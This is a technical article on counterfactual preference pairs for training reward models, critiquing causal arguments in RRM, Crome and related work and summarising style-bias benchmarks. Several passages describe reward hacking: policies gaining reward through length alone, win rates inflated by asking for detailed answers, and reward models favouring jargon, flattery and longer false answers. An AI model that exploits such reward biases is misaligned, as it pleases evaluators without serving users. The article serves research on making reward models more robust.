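# Counterfactual preference pairs for training reward models to ignore style

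## How reward models learn from pairs of answers, and how style gets in

A reward model estimates how much people would like a given answer to a prompt. It is usually a language model with a changed last layer, and it learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. It often also learns preferences its developers didn't intend. If the chosen answers tend to be longer or have more bullet points, for example, it learns to score answers higher for those features. Counterfactual preference pairs are one remedy. Each pair contains two answers, usually constructed with another language model, that differ in one respect and otherwise match as closely as possible. Developers add these pairs to the training data with labels that set how much the difference should affect the score.

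Developers need reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. Reward models are also used in best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute. The policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists filtering training data as a further use. Models that return a single number are still the standard choice for RLHF, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026), though *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes alternatives that write a critique first or judge by a list of criteria. Scoring mistakes tend to grow in all of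 these uses, because training and selection both favour the answers that the reward model overrates.

### From pairs to scores

To build the usual kind of reward model, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe it in *RewardBench*, developers take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs one number. Call that number r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. The preference data contain no scores, only winners and losers, so something has to connect the two. The connection is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

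P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 means the first has a 73% chance, and a margin of 2 means it has an 88% chance. Predictions depend only on the margin, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

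Training adjusts the model so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For a pair with margin m between the chosen and the rejected answer, the loss is

loss = −log σ(m)

which comes to 0.69 when the model is undecided, 0.13 when it is right by a margin of 2, and 2.13 when it is wrong by the same amount. Each pair pushes its own margin upwards with a force of 1 − σ(m). A pair that the model already gets right with some confidence therefore hardly pushes at all, and this turns out to matter for style.

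In some constructed pairs, neither answer should be preferred. Developers can label these pairs as ties, with a target probability of 50% for each answer. The loss is then −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m), where m is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest at m = 0, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together, whichever is higher.

The model described so far is pointwise. It scores each answer separately, and subtracting one score from the other gives the margin. A pairwise model instead takes the prompt and both answers together, marked A and B, and predicts the letter of the better one. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the pairwise design. It takes the probability of the letter "A" as the preference probability, and it randomly swaps the order of the answers during training so that the model does not learn to favour a position. The log-odds of "A" then serve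 as the margin. The pairwise design is more flexible because it can represent a cycle in which answer X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, which no set of single scores can do. It also takes more computation. Ranking 16 answers takes 16 readings with a pointwise model and 120 with a pairwise model that compares every pair. Neither design keeps style out, since a pointwise model can add a little to the score for every extra line and a pairwise model can compare the two lengths directly.

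### How an artifact gets into the score

An artifact is a feature of an answer that predicts the label without making the answer better. Liu and colleagues give a simple example. If the chosen answer is the longer one in 80% of the training pairs, a model that only counts tokens (the word fragments that language models read) is right 80% of the time.

If the longer answer wins in four pairs out of five, a model that knows only which answer is longer does best by giving the longer one a margin of about 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. Its average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50, and the formula doesn't distinguish a drop due to length from one due to content. On the pairs where the longer answer won, the push to widen the margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. On the fifth pair, where the shorter answer won, there is a push of 0.8 in the other direction. But these exceptions are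 hard to learn from because human labels are noisy. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on some older preference sets has a ceiling of 60 to 70% because annotators disagree. A model that cannot yet detect a factual error in the longer answer cannot tell whether that answer lost because of the error or because the annotator made a mistake. *DynaCF* (2026) makes the general point that training on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry objective alone can encourage such shortcuts.

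The 80% is a supposition, and the preference for longer answers in real data sets can be much weaker. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the rule "always pick the longer answer" agrees with the label. It agreed 55.7% of the time on WebGPT (questions with human judgements), 59.6% on technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% on a set of synthetic conversations. Surprisingly, when they sampled eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72 on WebGPT, where the preference for longer answers was weakest. They then followed individual pairs through training. Most margins stayed near zero, so the model learned little from most pairs. The pairs with large margins were overwhelmingly ones where it scored the longer answer higher, including most of those it got confidently wrong.

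They also replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and trained a policy on it. On WebGPT, this policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the synthetic conversations, the length-only policy won 64% and the other won 63%. The judges were language models, which may be biased toward long answers, so these results are better evidence of how little the reward model added than of answer quality.

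Length is the easiest artifact to count, but it isn't the only one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set. When just one of the two answers had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people assess quality, is an extreme case. The longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of its original comparisons, so no learner could separate length from quality using data like that.

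Some of the preference for longer answers is legitimate, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that people often favour more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for long answers. The artifact is the part of the preference for length that remains after accounting for useful detail, and ordinary preference pairs have no labels separating this part from the legitimate one.

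Singhal and colleagues tried balancing existing data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. On the synthetic conversations, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing also works only for features that somebody has thought to measure, and it discards data, whereas constructed pairs add to it.

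### One question, several constructed pairs

Take the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" and four answers to it.

- **Plain:** "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because water expands by about 9% when it freezes."
- **Long:** "Ice floats on water because of a difference in density. Ice is less dense than liquid water, and the reason it is less dense is that water expands when it freezes, by about 9%. This lower density is what keeps the ice at the surface."
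- **List:** the two facts of the plain answer as two bullet points under a bold heading, "Why ice floats".
- **Wrong:** "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because water shrinks by about 9% when it freezes."

A second prompt, "How do I renew a passport?", has an answer of its own about forms and photographs.

| Kind of pair | Prompt | Answers | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style-only | Ice | Plain and long, or plain and list | Tie; in some designs the plain answer wins |
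| Content-degrading | Ice | Plain and wrong | Plain wins |
| Mismatched-prompt, both answers foreign | Passport | Plain and long | Tie |
| Mismatched-prompt, one answer foreign | Ice | Plain and the passport answer | Plain wins |

In a style-only pair, the two answers have the same content but different styles, and the pair is labelled a tie. If the reward model scores the longer answer higher, the difference in scores increases the training loss. Some developers instead label the restyled answer as rejected, which trains the model to penalise the style rather than ignore it.

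In the content-degrading pair, by contrast, the plain answer and the wrong one differ by one verb. Length and layout therefore carry no information about the label, and the model can lower its loss only by using the fact that water does not shrink when it freezes. This is hard for reward models. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows the scores that one reward model gave to three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer got 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, got 4.47. The false sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics got 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores give the correct answer about a 45% chance of being preferred to the longer false one.

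In a mismatched-prompt pair, neither answer addresses the prompt, so the pair is labeled a tie. With a prompt about renewing a passport, for example, neither the plain answer nor the long one helps. If the reward model still prefers the long one, that preference must come from the answers alone, and the tie label penalizes it without anyone having to identify the feature responsible. When only one answer was written for a different prompt, the other is labeled as better, and the model has to use the prompt to tell which one fits.

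Each label is also a judgement by whoever builds the pair. A ten-year-old might be better served by the long answer about ice, which explains the same thing more slowly. If the prompt asked for one sentence, the plain answer should win. About all one can claim is that the tie holds for the prompt as written and for a fairly general reader.

### Where the idea comes from

The method predates its use on reward models. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that negative reviews became positive, or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on 1,700 of the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of originals but only 55.7% of edited reviews, barely better than chance. When trained on originals and edits together, it correctly classified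 92.0% of edited reviews, compared with 59.6% when trained on the same total number of originals. Words such as "horror" and "romantic" predicted the verdict in the original reviews. The editors left these words in place when they reversed the verdict, so the words no longer predicted it in the combined data. BERT, a larger network pretrained on a lot of text, lost only about five points on the edited reviews before it was trained on any edits, so strong pretrained models may gain less from the method.

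A second task in the same work resembles the passport example. A classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. One that saw only the second sentence scored 69%, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common class. Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite the first sentence and keep the second, so that the same second sentence appeared with different labels. The score of the classifier that saw only the second sentence then dropped to 44%. They also found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so even careful human editing left detectable traces.

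Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that edited examples helped no more than a similar amount of ordinary data. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributed this to a lack of variety in the edits. If every edit swaps a verb, the model learns to rely on verbs and neglects unedited features, such as numbers, that also decide the label. Joshi and He proved that in a simplified linear model this kind of augmentation can do worse than none. Under their assumptions, this happens whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal (measured as squared strength). In their experiments, a model trained on examples edited only by inserting words scored 67.8% on examples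 edited by replacing words, while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 75.2%. Editors also often flipped a label by adding "not", which strengthened an existing artifact that tied negation to contradiction.

Joshi and He distinguish edits that flip the label from edits that preserve it. Label-flipping edits help a model that reacts too little to relevant features, and label-preserving edits help one that reacts too much to irrelevant ones. Content-degrading pairs correspond to label-flipping edits, and style-only pairs to label-preserving edits. The warning about variety plausibly applies to both. For example, a thousand pairs whose only error is a reversed verb, like "shrinks" above, may teach a reward model to check only verbs.

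### The tests

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, contains about 3,000 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. It counts how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, so chance is 50%. RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, is harder. The model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so chance is 25%. Its sixth part, Ties, is scored differently. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one without scoring some right answers much higher than others.

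RM-Bench directly tests how style affects reward models. It pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and writes each in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type, lists). Its "hard" accuracy is measured on the comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Random guessing would score 50% on these, and a model that reliably prefers the more elaborate style scores lower.

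*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing, introducing typos and adding quotation marks. It measures how much accuracy drops on these pairs, where chance is 50%. One of the changes exposed an artifact in RewardBench's mathematics items, where every correct solution gave the final answer in a box and every incorrect one gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

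AlpacaEval tests policies instead of reward models. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and reports a win rate, where 50% means parity with the baseline, not random guessing. The judge tends to pick longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking for detailed answers instead of brief ones. Their length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's choices and then sets the length difference to zero, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Some room for gaming remains, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions alone could still move a model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

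## What the causal arguments prove, and under which assumptions

Three groups of researchers have used causal reasoning to argue that constructed pairs teach a reward model to ignore style. They all start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first can change the second. Their arguments hold in simple settings, such as when a reward model adds separate scores for content and style. But a neural network need not score answers that way, and none of the arguments proves that a trained model will ignore style when it compares two answers that both address the prompt.

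### The graph behind mismatched-prompt pairs

RRM (Liu et al.) draws a causal graph with six quantities: the prompt X, the two answers Y₁ and Y₂, a contextual signal S, an artifact A and the label C. S is a single number for how much better one answer meets the needs of the prompt than the other, so arrows run to it from X, Y₁ and Y₂. A is also a single number, but it depends only on the two answers. It covers differences in length, bold type, stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:" and anything else a model could notice without reading the prompt. An arrow runs from S to C, and the open question is whether one also runs from A to C.

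Two assumptions connect the graph to data. The first is that S and A contain everything that matters for the label:

P(C | X, Y₁, Y₂) = P(C | S, A)

The second assumption, called faithfulness, is that two quantities are statistically independent only where the arrows in the causal graph imply it. This rules out cases where two effects happen to cancel out.

Proposition 3.1 is that ordinary preference data cannot always reveal whether the arrow from A to C exists. The proof is a single example. Suppose the log-odds that the first answer wins are a weighted sum of S and A, and A is always twice as large as S. One labeller gives S a weight of 3 and A a weight of 0, and another gives each a weight of 1. Their choices follow the same probabilities, because S + 2S = 3S, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

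The correlation in real data is less extreme. At 0.9, a learner can in principle separate the two weights, but it needs more data. In ordinary linear regression, the variance of the estimated weight on A is about 5 times what it would be without the correlation, and at 0.99 it is about 50 times. The proposition is correct and rather modest, and it gives a good reason to collect pairs in which S and A do not vary together.

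It also leaves out a case that may be more common, in which the arrow from A to the label does exist. If annotators like bold type, their labels depend on A, and a model that learns this has fit the data correctly, even though the developer doesn't want it to. Adding ordinary data would then make the problem worse, because the model would learn the annotators' taste more precisely.

### What the second proposition needs

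The remedy is to add both kinds of mismatched-prompt pair, the ties and those with a winner. Proposition 3.2 is that after training on the original and added pairs together, there is no arrow from A to C. Liu and colleagues prove it by contradiction in two lines. If there were an arrow, A would not be independent of C given the two answers, and it would not be independent of C given S. The added pairs satisfy both independence relations, so there is no arrow.

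The first relation can't support the proof, because fixing the two texts also fixes their lengths and bullet points. A then can't vary, so it is independent of everything, whether or not there is an arrow.

The second relation is more informative, but the added pairs satisfy it only at the extremes, where either neither answer fits the prompt and S is about zero, or only one answer fits and S is very large. Pairs in which both answers fit lie between these extremes and keep their human labels. If those labels favour bold type, the combined training data also favour it in the comparisons that matter most in use.

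There is a setting in which the conclusion does follow. Suppose the score is a sum,

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w · a(y)

where q measures relevance and quality, a measures how much of the artifact the answer contains, and w is the weight the model puts on it. Suppose also that q is the same for all off-topic answers. In a pair with two off-topic answers, q cancels and the margin is w · (a(y₁) − a(y₂)). The tie label pushes this margin to zero, and if the two answers differ in a, that requires w = 0. The same w applies to on-topic answers, so the artifact stops affecting them too. This is the intuition behind the method, and for an additive score it is sound.

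Even then, the weight reaches zero only if the model fits the ties exactly. Otherwise, it is a compromise between the ties and the human labels. For the model whose only input is which answer is longer, adding one tie for every ordinary pair lowers the longer answer's average label from 80% to 65% and the best margin from 1.39 to 0.62. With three ties for every ordinary pair, the best margin is still 0.30.

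Some reward models are additive by design. ODIN, for example, computes the reward as the sum of a quality part and a length part. Liu and colleagues treat ODIN as a special case of their framework, but RRM does not require the network to be additive.

### A score that passes every test and still rewards style

Now suppose the score is a product instead:

r(x, y) = relevance × (quality + 2 · style)

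Relevance is 1 if the answer addresses the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Style is 1 for an answer with bullet points and 0 for a plain one. For example, a plain answer about why ice floats could have a quality of 3, and one with bullet points could have a quality of 2.

| Prompt | Answers | Scores | Label in the added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Plain ice answer, bulleted ice answer | 0 and 0 | Tie |
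| Ice | Plain ice answer, passport answer | 3 and 0 | Ice answer wins |
| Ice | Bulleted ice answer, passport answer | 4 and 0 | Ice answer wins |
| Ice | Plain ice answer, bulleted ice answer | 3 and 4 | None |

The score agrees with every label that the method adds, but in the last row it ranks the weaker answer first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it gives that answer a 73% chance of winning. Adding 10 points inside the brackets would make the score fit the "ice answer wins" labels more closely than the current margins of 3 and 4 do. The ice answers would then score 13 and 14, the passport answer would still score 0, and the margin between the two ice answers would not change.

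A product is close to the reward that minimizes the training loss. A model flexible enough to fit every pair reaches the lowest loss by matching the label frequencies for each kind of pair. If annotators favour bullet points, such a model gives bullet points a bonus when both answers are on topic and no bonus when both are off topic. The added labels never conflict with the human ones, because no added pair contains two on-topic answers. With enough data and capacity, the mismatched-prompt pairs would therefore not change the model's preferences between on-topic answers.

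Any benefit therefore has to come from the way networks generalise. A network may use a single representation of "has bullet points" for both relevant and irrelevant answers, in which case the ties would weaken it for both. This is plausible, especially after a short training run, but a causal graph of the data can't establish it because it is a claim about networks.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe the effect of such ties in almost the same terms as the counterexample. Their method, Crome, combines ties under unrelated prompts with rewrites that degrade or improve content. They write that if a model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, the ties teach it to reward them "only if the content of the answer is relevant". They present this as an advantage, but it also describes the product score, which rewards bullet points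 in every answer that addresses the prompt.

Adding content-degrading pairs doesn't rule out the product either. When both answers have the same style, the better one wins by 3 to 2 if they are plain and by 5 to 4 if they have bullet points, which matches the labels. A style-only pair under its own prompt exposes the problem. If two answers are equally good, the plain one scores 3 and the one with bullet points scores 5, and a tie label penalises that gap directly.

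Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. The conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on the 1,105 RewardBench items where the correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. An ordinary reward model scored 65.3%, a model trained with RRM's mismatched-prompt pairs scored 68.6%, and Crome scored 83.1%. A model that ignored length but often missed errors could also do badly on these items, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. But if RRM's pairs had removed a strong preference for length, the gain would probably have been larger than 3.3 points.

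### Truth can be independent of the prompt too

Another weakness of the graph is that it defines the artifact A as everything about the answers that doesn't depend on the prompt, which isn't the same as style. "Water shrinks by about 9% when it freezes" is false under any prompt, and instructions for making a weapon are dangerous under most prompts. If a developer puts the correct and the false answer about ice under the passport prompt and labels them a tie, this trains the model to treat a true statement and a false one as equal under that prompt.

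Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem for safety. The reward model could learn the wrong lesson from a tie between a safe and an unsafe answer, or from a pair in which an unsafe answer, rejected in the original data, wins because the other answer is off topic. They suggest removing such pairs with a separate safety model, or using AI feedback based on rules about safety, style and factuality. They also suspect that their smaller model got worse at safety and reasoning because both are context-free.

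The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. If the prompt asks for a table, the table is part of what the prompt requires, and layout belongs to S.

In the additive model, ties that remove the weight on length also remove any weight on truth that the model applies regardless of the prompt. A model that multiplies by relevance avoids this because it can reward truth only in on-topic answers, but it can keep its bonus for bullet points in the same way. The method works as intended only if the network makes the reward for content, but not for style, depend on relevance, and the tie labels don't indicate which features are content and which are style.

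### Crome's theorem

Srivastava and colleagues give a separate causal argument for content-degrading pairs. They divide the features of an answer into causal attributes, such as accuracy, which determine its true reward, and spurious attributes, such as length, which are only correlated with it. They assume that the link between causal attributes and reward would stay the same if other people labelled the answers or another model wrote them, while the correlations with spurious attributes might change. The rewriter then needs only a list of the causal attributes, which it changes one at a time. This is useful because there are many possible style features and nobody has a complete list of them.

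Their theorem concerns how well a learner could recover the true reward from such rewrites. It rests on five assumptions:

- Every attribute is either present or absent. There are k causal attributes and ℓ spurious ones.
- The true reward is a weighted sum of causal attributes and of products of two causal attributes, and most of the weights are zero.
- The learner may also use spurious attributes, products of two spurious attributes, and products of a spurious and a causal one.
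- Each rewrite flips one randomly chosen causal attribute and leaves the other causal attributes as they were.
- No spurious attribute is an effect of a causal one, so the rewrite leaves all the spurious attributes unchanged.

With 5 causal and 100 spurious attributes, the true reward could use 15 terms, while the learner has 5,565 to choose from. The learner sees the exact difference in true reward between each answer and its rewrite. Among all the sets of weights that reproduce these differences, it picks the one with the smallest total absolute size. This is a version of the Lasso, a regression method that sets weights to zero wherever it can. With m rewrites, the theorem bounds the error in the weights, with high probability, by

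c · T · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m))

where c is a constant and T is the total size of the true weights, leaving out a few of the largest. If the true reward uses only those few, T is zero and the learner recovers it perfectly.

The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm, so with 100 causal attributes, going from 100 to 10,000 spurious ones would require about 74% more rewrites to keep the second term the same. If the theorem carried over to real training, a developer would not need to work out which style features a model might exploit.

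The proof uses the fact that an answer and its rewrite have the same style, so any term that depends only on style cancels when the learner subtracts one reward from the other. The pairs therefore provide no information about that term, and a bonus of 2 points for bullet points fits them as well as a bonus of 200. The Lasso sets the bonus to zero only because it penalizes large weights. Reward model training has no comparable rule for leaving style out, and it includes the original preference pairs, where style does predict the label. Crome relies on ties under unrelated prompts to remove the bonus, but the theorem doesn't cover those ties. The theorem also assumes that the learner is given exact reward differences, whereas a reward model is trained only on which answer won.

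The constants also make the bound too loose to be useful for Crome's experiments. The proof requires the "few largest" weights to number fewer than k/80. The experiments use 5 attributes for each prompt, so this number is zero and T includes every weight. With the proof's constant of 4√2, the bound is then at least 4.5 times the total size of the true weights, so even a learner that set every weight to zero would have an error below the bound.

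The proof also appears to have a gap. One step treats the average square of each feature difference as close to 1. But a rewrite flips only one of the k causal attributes, so any given attribute usually stays the same, and its average squared difference is 4/k. The proof requires k to be above 80, which makes this average less than 0.05. Rescaling the features would correct this, but it would also cancel the factor of 1/k that was supposed to make the features nearly uncorrelated. The remaining correlations depend on how closely style and content go together in the original answers, which is the problem the rewrites were meant to remove. A repaired theorem might hold if those correlations are weak.

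The 2026 version omits the theorem, apart from a brief remark about the size of the error, and lists formal guarantees of invariance to spurious attributes as future work. It also changes the description of the method from "grounded in" a causal model to "inspired by" one, which seems right.

### What real rewrites do to the assumptions

Real rewrites most clearly violate the fifth assumption, that style stays fixed when content changes. Both versions of the work include the caveat that some spurious attributes change along with the causal ones, and the causal graph in each version shows influence in both directions between the two groups.

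A worked example in the 2026 version shows how this happens. The prompt asks for a table with two possible causes of global warming. To make the answer less complete, the rewriter emptied the cells that described the causes. The new answer is much less complete, but also much shorter. If this happens regularly, length predicts the label within the constructed pairs, and two explanations fit the same data, as in Proposition 3.1.

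The fourth assumption, that each rewrite changes only one causal attribute, holds little better in this example. To make the answer less clear, the rewriter removed the sentence explaining that greenhouse gases trap heat, which also made the answer less complete. A single sentence can contribute to several attributes, and a rewriter can hardly delete it without affecting all of them.

Srivastava and colleagues respond by placing the rewritten pairs under unrelated prompts and labelling them as ties, so that the style changes that accompanied the content changes are not rewarded there. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on the same kind of generalisation as RRM. A model could fit every label by learning that a short answer is worse when it is on topic and no worse when it is off topic.

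### Can length change while content stays the same?

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) covers only one artifact, length, and centres its argument on separating length from content. In its causal graph, the prompt influences both the content and the length of an answer, content and length together determine the text, and the text determines the reward. Content and length may also influence each other.

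In the causal argument, each answer is a point on a plane, with content on one axis and length on the other. Natural answers lie on a narrow band, because longer ones usually say more. If a developer just asks for a longer answer, both content and length change. To find the effect of length alone, the developer needs an answer with the same content at a different length. Such answers lie off the band and are rare in ordinary data, which is a good argument for constructing pairs instead of searching for them.

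The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that an answer splits, at least approximately, into content and length, and that both affect the reward only through the text. The second is that a rewriter can change one without changing the other. The third is that when two answers are about the same length, any difference in preference reflects the quality of their content.

The third assumption is the easiest to fault. Two answers of equal length can still differ in tone, confidence or layout, and any of these may affect a reward model's score. "About the same length" is also a loose standard. Kim and colleagues sort answers into five bins with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and treat answers in the same bin as equally long. An answer of 370 tokens counts as the same length as one of 210, although it is 76% longer. The top bin runs from 377 to 5,220 tokens, though only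 about 5.6% of answers are longer than 512. Finer bins would fix the length problem but would not control for layout, which their rewriter can change when it turns prose into bullet points to adjust length.

Kim and colleagues give a formal argument for the second assumption. Counterfactual questions usually involve two incompatible histories, such as what would have happened to a patient who died if the same patient had received the drug. No experiment can observe both. They apply a criterion from earlier work, under which an experiment can produce the counterfactual if it never has to set the same variable in two conflicting ways. They set length through an instruction in the prompt and content by copying it from a reference answer, so there is no conflict.

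That shows the experiment is coherent if the two controls are independent, but it doesn't show that they are. Kim and colleagues note that adding "Answer in 5 words" to "What is an apple?" may change the content as well as the length. To address this, they tell the rewriter to preserve the core meaning and then use a classifier to check the result, so the second assumption depends on how well the rewriter and the classifier work.

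They also state, without proof, that training on such pairs can produce a reward model in which the largest effect of length is no greater than the smallest effect of content. As written, the inequality can't hold in general, because it compares signed differences, and swapping the better and worse content reverses the sign of one side. If it's meant to compare the sizes of the effects, it's extremely demanding, because two answers can differ by a trivial detail and length would have to matter no more than that detail.

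A rewriter can often lengthen an answer without changing its content, even though longer answers usually say more. The plain answer about ice takes 16 words to say that ice is less dense than water and why. Repetition can stretch it to 40 words with the same facts, but cutting it to five would remove either the reason or the figure. Every set of facts has some minimum length, and only an answer well above that minimum can be shortened without losing anything.

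This affects how Kim and colleagues assign labels. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer to a short one, but prefers the short one once the rewriter has cut the long answer to match. If most such rewrites reverse the choice, they conclude that length drove the original preference, and they train the model to favour the answer that was originally short. That conclusion is right if the long answer was padded. But if it contained five useful points and the shortened version has room for only three, both preferences may have been correct, and the new label penalises the model for responding to the lost content. They discard pairs that are four bins apart, which removes the most extreme cases, but a pair three bins apart can still require cutting a 400-token answer to under 100.

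Lengthening concise answers avoids this problem but creates a smaller one. The padded text has the right content, but it doesn't resemble the long answers that people and models normally write, which are long because they include examples, qualifications and extra steps. A reward model can learn not to reward repetition and still overrate long answers that look substantial. Kim and colleagues recognise that their counterfactual answers may lie outside the natural range, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that the method assumes "a clean separation between content and length". That assumption is reasonable for padding, but when one explanation is longer than another because it explains more, the difference between them may not divide into content and length.

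## Measuring style bias with matched answers, and choosing which features to vary

The causal arguments assume that someone knows which features of an answer are style. To build pairs, a developer must find out which features sway the reward model, then decide how much each should count. Matched answers help with both. If two answers differ only in layout, the model's choice between them shows how strongly it rewards layout, and people's judgments of the same two answers show how much they care about it.

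### What reward models choose and what people choose

Bharadwaj and colleagues made this comparison for five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions per feature. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is plainly worse.

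OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question and rewrote the answer to amplify the feature. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair. They could call a tie, and the majority decided. Paid recruits judged four of the features. Three of the authors judged vagueness because the questions needed specialist knowledge, and they knew what the study was about.

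For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model scores the amplified answer higher and 0 if it doesn't. Let hᵢ be 1 if most of the human raters prefer the amplified answer and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

The human skew is the same average taken over hᵢ. A model and its raters can have identical skews and still disagree on every question. For example, if the model chooses the list on only one half of the questions and the raters choose it on only the other half, each skew is 50% and miscalibration is 100%.

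| Feature | How often reward models chose the amplified answer | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

These are averages over four reward models. With 100 pairs per feature, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gaps for length and jargon are too large to be chance.

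In the most instructive row, jargon, the models chose the jargon-heavy answer 47.5% of the time, while people chose it only about a fifth of the time, so the models favored jargon far too much. A developer who assumed that an unbiased model would choose the jargon-heavy answer half the time would miss this bias.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. This miscalibration rate was 12.6% for structure, 40.6% for sycophancy, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Two judges who independently chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% and 20.9% of the time would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The reward models did no better than that, so their choices on jargon gave essentially no information about what people preferred.

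Some of the disagreement comes from the raters, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties and three-way splits, then scored each remaining pair 1 if all three raters agreed and 2/3 if they split two to one. Raters tossing coins would average about 75%. The actual averages were 85.7% for vagueness and 80.7% for structure, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. A majority vote on a single length pair is therefore weak evidence about that pair, and even an ideal reward model would often disagree with it. The human skew is more trustworthy because it averages over many votes, and noise would pull it towards 50% rather than down to 33.7%.

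A smaller concern about the structure figures is that the list of prompts gives exactly the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, since people clearly saw a difference between the answers, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the pairs didn't isolate structure.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the model somewhat favored answers with more of a feature, while people slightly favored answers with less.

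The training data partly explain this. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the jargon answer in the matched pairs. The two datasets had different raters and questions, but a likely reason for the gap is that ordinary answers with technical terms also tend to be more expert, while in matched pairs the content is the same and the terms are mostly a nuisance.

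### Why the target isn't always zero

Structure is different because people like it too. Annotators favoured lists in the training data, and in the matched pairs people chose the structured answer about as often as the reward models did. A model trained to be indifferent to structure would pick between the two layouts at random and disagree with people on half the pairs, compared with 12.6% before that training. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use the human skew as the target, whatever it is.

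*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 49,865 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160, and the winners more often had bold type, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 showed similar but stronger preferences in a separate set of comparisons. The answers it chose averaged 325 words and those it rejected 239, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not.

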